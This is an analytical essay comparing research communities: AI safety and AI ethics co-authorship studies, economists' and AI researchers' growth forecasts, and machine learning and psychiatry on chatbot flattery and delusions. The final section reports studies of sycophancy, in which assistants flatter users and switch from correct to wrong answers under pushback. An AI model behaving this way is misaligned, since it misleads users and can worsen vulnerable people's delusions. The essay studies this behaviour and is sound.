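Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 machine learning and language processing conferences. To find the relevant ones, they wrote a list of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and a list of 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing".

On a test set of 225 papers the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords caught about 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but also flagged many that belonged to neither group. The researchers therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each remaining title and abstract and discard papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

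Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by the number of keywords it matched from both lists. A paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, papers that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6 percent were pure safety, 45.9 percent were pure ethics and 9.5 percent were mixed. Some of these classifications depend on which list a keyword is on. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, although ethics researchers have long asked banks and courts to explain automated decisions.

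Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of the lines join two people from the same community. This share is their measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Because the two communities are similar in size, the share would be about 50 percent if researchers chose co-authors without regard to community.

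The network left out authors with only one paper, about 78 percent of the total. Of the 4,564 who remained, 27 percent had written only on safety, 22 percent only on ethics, and 51 percent on both. With that much overlap, the community seems unlikely to be as divided as the 83.1 percent figure suggests.

The explanation seems to be who was counted. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. For every collaboration between the communities, those percentages imply 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Then 4.92 of every 5.92 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, stay within a community. This calculation is exact only if it treats everyone as belonging to one community or the other, so researchers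 with a mixed record were either left out or assigned to a side. If they were left out, the 83.1 percent describes only the specialists' collaborations, not those of the other half.

In a second network, which links papers that share an author, homophily was 71.2 percent overall but only 46.5 percent for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. A few people who write many papers on both subjects could account for most of those links.

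### Testing the network against chance

In any co-authorship network, many of the shortest paths between researchers pass through a few people with many collaborators. Roytburg and Miller found that the 1 percent of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They concluded that contact between the two communities depends on a few brokers.

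They checked this in two ways. First, they kept the network as it was and randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The top 1 percent then lay on 52.9 percent of the paths. Second, they kept each author's number of collaborators but randomly changed who those collaborators were, and the figure fell to 38.3 percent. Shuffling the labels is the better test of a division between safety and ethics because it changes only who belongs to which community. The actual figure differs from the shuffled-label figure by 5.1 percentage points, so most of the concentration would exist even if the labels meant nothing.

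Roytburg and Miller also removed the busiest authors in batches and called the links between the communities fragile, because the share of paths through the top authors fell quickly. But that share fell at least as far in the comparison networks. After they removed 200 people, the share of paths through the top 5 percent of authors dropped from 88.1 to 50.8 percent in the real network, from 86.4 to 47.5 percent with shuffled labels, and from 77.0 to 18.3 percent with random collaborators. A network of any two groups of scientists might behave the same way.

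Their last test measured the share of researcher pairs who could be connected in five steps or fewer, where each step is a shared paper. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected, against 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. This difference does not by itself establish a barrier between the communities, because ethics researchers were connected to each other slightly less often (15.0 percent) than to safety researchers. Pairs of safety researchers were connected 23.6 percent of the time.

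The average for pairs within one community was 19.3 percent, also below the 21.5 percent expected under shuffled labels. One likely reason is that someone with twenty papers has more chances to write on both subjects than someone with two, so the best-connected people tend to have mixed records. Shuffling gives many of them a "safety" or "ethics" label that they don't have, which raises the expected figure. Pairs across the two communities were 2.4 points less likely to connect within five steps than pairs inside one community. Within seven steps the gap was 1.0 point, which chance could explain.

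The evidence for a divide is therefore strongest for direct co-authorship and weak for more distant connections. Even the co-authorship result lacks a comparison with other pairs of fields. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition presumably also write mostly with others in their own field, and that isn't usually considered a schism. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which matters more for safety than for ethics. Researchers can also read each other's work without writing together, as Swanson's argument about fish oil requires.

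### What the papers say about the other community

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed 3,555 papers, retrieved up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two ethics conferences. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection, from 35 laboratories and organisations, and from individual researchers. Sorting papers by source avoids the problem with keywords, but it puts a safety laboratory's paper on fairness in the safety group.

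They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other community's positions. Integration measures how far it brings the two communities' concerns together in one argument. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
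|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text could not be found. Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the rest. Coexistence covers papers that place the other community's concerns beside their own without discussing the tension between them. Confrontation covers papers that try to discredit the other side, most of them written by ethics researchers. Bridging covers papers that set out where the two sides disagree and look for work they could do together.

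A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked them by scoring 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 others chosen at random. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

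They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures partly measure how persuasive the model's explanations were, so they are not independent evidence that it was right. A second person who never saw the explanations would have been a better check.

The model's errors matter little for the 95.4 percent figure but a good deal for the count of 59 bridging papers. The two researchers checked only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model had first classed as disengaged. If the model had misclassified 2 percent of those 3,360, it would have missed about 67 papers, more than the 59 in the bridging group.

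Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the communities, but a paper can also score low because those tensions are irrelevant to its topic. A paper on how a robot arm copes with faulty sensors has no reason to discuss racial bias, yet it counts as disengaged. An ethics paper on how companies train models to follow human values also counts as disengaged unless it addresses what safety researchers think about the subject. It is more informative than the scores that 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other community. Most of the rest mention it only in passing.

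The two literatures may also be moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of titles and abstracts year by year and found that safety papers had become more similar to ethics papers. They caution that researchers who write with the help of AI may simply have begun to sound alike.

### Risks that one community studies and risks that both do

Some subjects appear almost entirely in one literature. Only ethics researchers write much about racial disparity, facial recognition, software that manages workers, the collection of personal data without consent, and the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions. Only safety researchers write much about collusion between AI systems, systems that improve themselves, and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They also study whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. Ethics researchers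 often involve people in designing the systems that will affect them, which safety researchers hardly ever do.

The two communities also share other problems, usually under different names. Both want to know why a system produced a particular output. Ethics researchers ask for explanations that a person refused a loan can understand and use. Safety researchers try to work out what a model's internal parts do, which they call mechanistic interpretability, so that they can monitor and control the model. When a model is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers measure the loss of performance, and ethics researchers ask whether a model that was fair has become unfair.

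Both communities also doubt the tests used to judge AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and safety researchers who found that a tool meant to detect whether a model is being truthful might only detect whether a sentence contains a negation. In both cases the test may not measure what it is meant to, so a psychologist who designs questionnaires could probably help both groups.

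A problem studied in one literature may sometimes contribute to a problem studied in the other. Safety researchers list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, among the ways a system can stray from its designers' goals. Ethics researchers list emotional over-reliance on AI among their concerns. A chatbot that flatters people may well lead some of them to rely on it too much, but neither list includes this connection.

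A safeguard that one community favours can cause a harm that the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for stopping language models from producing toxic text have biased the models against marginalised groups. Engineers who measured only toxicity would have considered these methods successful. Together, the two communities had the knowledge to expect this cross-field effect.

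The papers that bridge the two literatures rarely deal with effects of this kind. About 31 percent of them concern moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged papers, and many discuss whose values a model should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual inputs or attacks, although about 20 percent of the disengaged papers do. So far, researchers from the two communities have engaged with each other mostly on values and much less on engineering.

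### The case for bridging and the case for separate lines of inquiry

One argument for closer contact between the two communities is that if they don't read each other's work, each will reinvent what the other already knows, and neither will take on problems that need both kinds of knowledge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only six of the 163 papers in the three rarer modes examine whether many AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together. They suggest that researchers systematically study how safeguards from the two sides interfere with each other. Roytburg and Miller add that official reports on AI repeat the split, so governments get only one side's view from each report.

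There is a reasonable case for keeping the two fields separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging them, accept that separate groups can pursue their own lines of inquiry without diluting them for the sake of compromise. Confrontation can also be useful, because it forces people to state assumptions that those who agree with them would not question. Researchers who ignore the dispute may get more done. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend bridging the fields on particular problems, and leave open whether anyone should try to merge the communities or their philosophies.

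Jacobs's example of AIDS research supports this narrower aim, since the two groups of scientists only had to know of each other's work. The weak point in the case for bridging is that neither team measured whether the separation it found does harm. Roytburg and Miller do not point to a harm that someone missed because safety and ethics researchers had not worked together, and the evidence about toxic text is a single example, which cannot show how often this happens. A useful study would take a list of known AI harms and record which community first described each one and how long the other took to notice it.

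Merging the two literatures would also face practical obstacles that have little to do with values. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers and found that money and time affect who does which kind of research. One lost a grant and had to drop a planned study, costing about $300,000, of how people's brains respond to working with AI. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. All the groups surveyed considered research with human participants more useful than their current practice would suggest, but technical researchers valued it less than sociotechnical researchers did and collaborated across disciplines least. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared only about improving test scores, said they had to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the work look like ordinary AI research.

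### A joint conference

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the main attempt to bring the two communities into one organisation. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group and IASEAI member, traces the association's origin to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and IASEAI became a registered nonprofit that November.

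Its first conference was held in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Margaret Mitchell, who helped devise model cards, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*. The second conference was held at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

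The association has also started to publish the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, whose website lists 58 items, including a paper on which household chores people would like robots to take over and another on how language models handle private information. A researcher who works on both safety and ethics now has somewhere to send a paper that neither community's usual reviewers would know how to judge, though a hiring committee may not give her credit for it.

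Early opinions are mixed on whether the conference connects the two fields. Bo and colleagues' interviewees liked having such a place, but one said that the chances to make contact "didn't quite work this year", and another that "the safety groups have money and presence". The association depends partly on a funder from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, recommended grants of $1.85 million (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and $1.95 million (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026).

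Roytburg and Miller welcomed the association but noted that its call for papers put safety and ethics into separate tracks. They proposed sessions that accept only papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both sides. Evidence from physics journals suggests that the choice of reviewers would matter, though the co-author rule could also produce partnerships in name only. Anyone could measure the conference's progress by scoring its papers for engagement and integration, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did with the papers they studied, and comparing the share that bridge the two fields with the 1 or 2 percent elsewhere.

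## Economists and AI researchers on economic growth

Economists and AI researchers have both tried to estimate how much AI will add to economic growth, and their answers are far apart. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports published forecasts for the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year. The US economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947, which doubles it about every 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three.

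### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the effect of AI on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. If a task accounts for 2 percent of the economy and its cost falls by 10 percent, total productivity rises by about 0.2 percent. For AI, the calculation over ten years is

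productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

The share of tasks, 4.6 percent, is the product of two estimates. In one study, raters judged that language models could greatly speed up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. Another study estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of such tasks within ten years.

The cost saving also has two parts, the saving on labour and labour's share of the cost. Acemoglu estimated the labour saving at 27 percent by averaging two experiments from 2023, in which AI raised the productivity of customer-service agents by 14 percent and of people doing writing tasks by 40 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4 percent. An earlier draft used a labour share of 57 percent, which gave a gain of 0.71 percent.

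Acemoglu considered even 0.66 percent too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. After allowing for harder tasks, he put the gain below 0.53 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his forecast that GDP will rise by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

### Putting newer models into the formula

Each input depends on something about AI in 2023 staying true for ten years. The 20 percent figure will hold only if AI does not learn to do many more kinds of work. It is based on judgements that raters made when GPT-4 was new. AI systems have since begun to do software and research tasks that take a skilled person hours, so a newer rating would presumably be higher.

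The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Firms often have to build this software for one purpose, while they can use a general chatbot for many tasks without building anything, so the figure may be too low for language models. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

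By using an average saving of 27 percent, Acemoglu assumes that AI will help workers no more in 2034 than it did in 2023. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) tested translators with models of different sizes and found that larger models helped them more. In translation, models the size of those in the customer-service and writing experiments would deliver about 55 and 73 percent of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. If the same ratios held in the original experiments, a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the saving from 14 to about 25 percent in customer service and from 40 to about 55 percent in writing. The average saving would then be 40 percent, and Acemoglu's total would rise to about 1 percent, which is still small.

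*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) ran similar experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and extended the trend ten years into the future. It multiplied 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent. The result is productivity growth of about 20 percent over the decade, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

Much of that difference comes from the method of calculation, not from better models. The calculation leaves out the 23 percent factor for profitability, and restoring that factor lowers the result to 4.6 percent. It also treats a 175 percent productivity gain as a 175 percent cost saving, but a worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs only 64 percent less time for each unit. With both changes, the gain is about 1.7 percent, which is two and a half times Acemoglu's estimate and rests on a ten-year extrapolation.

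Economists also get different results from the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on each input differently from Acemoglu and estimated 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his 0.07 (Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*).

Yet the formula cannot produce growth of 30 percent a year with any plausible inputs. If AI halved the cost of 40 percent of all tasks, productivity would rise by 20 percent over ten years, or about 1.8 percent a year. The highest forecasts depend on effects that the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside its effect on research and development. The critique suggests that even a modest change there, such as more fields making discoveries with large amounts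 of computing, could double the rate of productivity growth.

### AI that can do research

In a standard growth model, output depends on capital, labour and the stock of ideas. With ideas held fixed, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. A country can add capital by saving and investing, but it cannot add workers that way, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the one before.

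AI that could do nearly all work would remove this limit, because companies could add labour by buying more computer chips. The chips would produce more output, which companies would spend on more chips. If some AI systems also did research, the stock of ideas would grow too. Doubling capital and AI labour would then more than double output, and each doubling of output could take less time than the last.

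Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed the arguments for such explosive growth in 2024. They estimated a roughly 50 percent chance of it by 2100, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They also listed reasons it might not happen, including regulation, physical limits and failure to make AI do what people want.

The two also helped build *GATE* (2025), a model that quantifies this loop. It starts from compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run AI. The share of tasks that AI can do rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute, until AI can do essentially every task. Automation raises output, and the model sets how much of that output to invest in more compute to make households best off over their lifetimes. With the default settings, the modeled world economy is growing by 30 percent a year by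 2035.

The same settings imply that the best level of investment in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion. The five largest US technology investors spent $448 billion that year on capital projects of all kinds. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity, or the model omits reasons for caution, such as doubt about whether more compute will automate the remaining tasks. Erdil has said he does not expect 30 percent growth in the US over the next ten years.

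Some economists reach similar numbers when they start from similar assumptions. Cunningham's list includes a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do all work within 20 years. In that scenario, growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent because people compete with cheap machines.

### The slowest task

Many economists reply that the tasks AI cannot do will limit the gains from those it can. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI can do nine of them instantly. The job still takes one hour, so a worker can finish at most ten times as many jobs. The same could happen across an economy. As automated goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever still needs human time. Baumol's cost disease is a related effect, named after William Baumol, who pointed out that services such as live music become relatively more expensive because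 musicians cannot play a quartet any faster.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two recent versions of this argument. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but people cannot easily substitute one task for another. Growth then slows because human labour improves slowly. In a second paper, Jones describes the remaining tasks as "weak links" that prevent the acceleration one might expect.

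In the ten-hour example, the weak link limits how much output can rise but does not determine how quickly it rises. A tenfold rise over a century is about 2.3 percent a year, which would look like ordinary growth, while the same rise within ten years is 26 percent a year. Similarly, in a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

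The economists' reply is therefore strongest if AI remains unable to do some important tasks for decades. Caring for people, building things and getting permission to build them are plausible examples. The reply is weaker if each bottleneck attracts investment that soon removes it. But even full automation might not remove every limit, since some experiments have to be done in sequence and a crop takes a season to grow.

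### Asking both professions the same questions

Published forecasts are hard to compare because their authors assume different things about AI. Earlier surveys are also hard to compare because they asked different groups different questions. One asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and another asked leading economists whether AI would raise growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked both groups the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the survey together with academic economists.

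The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy), 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave their own forecasts, then forecasts for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median answers.

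| Forecast for the US | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Workers' share of output in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |

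Economists and AI researchers agree about the next few years and differ moderately about 2050. Neither group's median forecast comes close to 30 percent growth, even in the rapid scenario. The economists explained that technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

These results probably understate the gap between economists and the most optimistic people in AI. Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, and half of the AI experts work in policy rather than building AI. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth, which Karger and colleagues suspect may have pulled their answers toward historical rates.

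### Different forecasts of AI or different economics

Before the survey, the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that most forecasters would agree on AI's economic effects if they agreed on what AI will be able to do.

Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty about the future, 16.1 percent from differences in the growth economists expected within the same AI scenario, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. So about 98 percent of the disagreement between economists was about the economic effects of a given AI scenario.

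The result arises partly because the economists expected rapid AI progress to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. In their median forecasts, rapid progress raises growth to 2030 by less than one percentage point, so moving from a 7 percent chance to a 20 percent chance changes an economist's expected growth by only about a tenth of a point. The same difference in odds would matter far more to someone who expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20 percent a year.

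The calculation also covers disagreement among economists, not between economists and AI experts. The medians are a better guide to how the two groups differ. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a 7 to 20 percent chance, and the middle half of AI experts gave it 5 to 20 percent. Because these ranges are almost the same, different capability forecasts explain little of the gap between the groups' growth forecasts in this sample. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the gap for the late 2040s widened from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. This suggests that they disagree about how AI would affect the economy, though respondents may also have pictured different machines when they read the same description.

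The published forecasts differ in their assumptions about both AI's capabilities and the economy's response. Acemoglu's gap with Aghion and Bunel comes from the inputs, including how much AI helps and how many tasks firms will automate. The gap between the survey and GATE looks mostly economic. When economists assumed that AI had surpassed people at most tasks, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s rose only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, still more than 26 percentage points below GATE's figure for 2035. Capabilities explain some of the remaining gap, because in GATE, AI can eventually do every task, while the survey's scenario stops at most of them.

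### What keeps the two fields apart

Besiroglu spoke about this disagreement at Stanford. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* summarises several reasons for economists' scepticism. Economists trust the steady growth since the Second World War, prefer simple models that they can check against data, and tend to study how a technology changes existing tasks more than which new tasks it might take over. These habits are sensible for forecasting an ordinary year, but they make it hard to study a technology whose main effects would lie outside the data.

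The two fields also publish at different speeds. The main machine learning conferences usually decide on a paper within a few months, while economics journals often take a year or more. Economists largely avoid this delay by circulating drafts, which AI researchers can read at once. The experiments are the slower step because researchers need time to recruit workers and follow them, and companies release new models in the meantime. Acemoglu's paper moved fairly quickly, from a draft in April 2024 to a 2025 journal issue, but the experiments behind its 27 percent figure used models that were already out of date.

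In "The Superiority of Economists" (2015), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Etienne Ollion and the economist Yann Algan argued that economics is unusually insular and cites the other social sciences less than they cite it. Machine learning is even further from economics than those fields are. Many of the arguments for explosive growth, meanwhile, appear in preprints, reports and forum posts that no economics referee has reviewed. Papers written jointly by economists and AI researchers face the same penalties in review as other interdisciplinary work.

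Researchers often reuse numbers from other fields or institutions without examining the assumptions behind them. The forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, and an International Monetary Fund forecast for Europe both use the 23 percent figure from computer vision, so their broad agreement with Acemoglu is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be. The climate paper *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) sets AI's effect on productivity at half of Acemoglu's central estimate and calls this deliberately cautious. A low figure is cautious about growth but not clearly cautious about the climate, because faster growth could bring both more emissions and more money to cut them.

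### Joint work on self-improving AI

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal (2025), asks economists to take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) describes his conversations at an AI conference and lists what he thought was needed, including more economic forecasts and more theory about what AI systems can do.

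He and eight other economists have since tried to supply some of that theory in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI could speed up AI research. Two of the nine work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one is affiliated with Epoch AI. Two of the nine, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, also worked on the survey, so a few people seem to account for much of the contact between the fields.

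The paper asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. The main loop has two steps. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1.

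The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that each point adds about 9 percent.

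On these numbers the product is about 0.6, so progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips. The team calls the calculation very rough, and its result depends heavily on the first term. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests, and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the present 9 percent. But research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

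The model also separates narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at improving its own algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, without becoming much better at nursing or negotiating. AI researchers could then see their own work speed up dramatically while economists correctly report little change in GDP.

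Neither economists nor AI researchers have the data needed to find out whether this is happening. The paper lists what AI companies could publish, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. It also suggests that companies randomly vary how much staff and computing research teams get, to see which matters more. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

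## Chatbot flattery and mental illness: machine learning and psychiatry

Until 2025, machine-learning researchers who studied flattery in chatbots and psychiatrists who treated delusions had little reason to think they were working on the same subject, unlike economists and AI researchers, who disagree about growth but know they are discussing the same thing. The machine-learning researchers had a good idea why chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the psychiatrists knew that it is dangerous to agree with a delusion, a fixed false belief that resists evidence. Together, these suggest that a chatbot could make some people ill, or make ill people worse.

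### Why chatbots agree with their users

To turn a language model into a chatbot, companies commonly ask people to choose the better of two answers it has written, over many such pairs. The companies then train a second program, the preference model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

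In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

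Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of human choices. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. They fitted the equation

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if the feature fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is the weight people give to that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. If the answers differ on only one feature, which fits A better and has a weight of 0.24, the probability that people prefer A is 56 percent instead of 50. That is about the largest effect found for any single feature. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, but people also preferred truthful answers, so the same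 training rewards both flattery and accuracy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a later paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), complicates this explanation. They distinguished inappropriate agreement from agreement with a user who is right, and measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries.

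The gap was often, but not always, largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made an invalid claim about morality or their dealings with other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether training on human choices produces flattery therefore depends on whom a company asks and what it asks them to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a chatbot can become more sycophantic after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Adding an earlier conversation with someone else also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Someone who confides in a chatbot for weeks may give it similar context, but the study used invented users and only one reply from each model, so it did not test the effects of such long use.

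### Østergaard's question

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots could produce delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as saying that the idea began as a "gut feeling" after he tried ChatGPT.

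There were no verified cases, so Østergaard made up examples. In one, a patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a patient thinks he and ChatGPT have worked out how to save the planet from climate change. *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the main explanation in Østergaard's editorial was the strain of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine. Østergaard thought the danger was greater if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas, and he urged psychiatrists to try the technology so they would recognise such cases.

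In Swanson's terms, A is training on people's approval, B is a chatbot that agrees with almost anything, and C is a worsening delusion. Machine-learning papers studied the link from A to B, and psychiatrists understood the link from B to C. This case differs from that of fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome because Østergaard had already guessed the outcome. The mechanism was described in machine-learning papers that he had no professional reason to read.

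### Whether the two literatures met in time

The editorial came out two months before Sharma and colleagues' paper and so could not have cited it, although other AI researchers had described sycophancy by 2022. The paper's four tests of the assistants used mathematics, arguments, poems and trivia, and none simulated a user whose false belief was a symptom of illness.

Two years later, Østergaard published a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), in which he linked the reported cases to research on sycophancy, as Dolan reports. The journal received the text on 24 July 2025 and accepted it two days later, so slow publishing did not cause the delay. By then, newspapers and magazines had described people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT.

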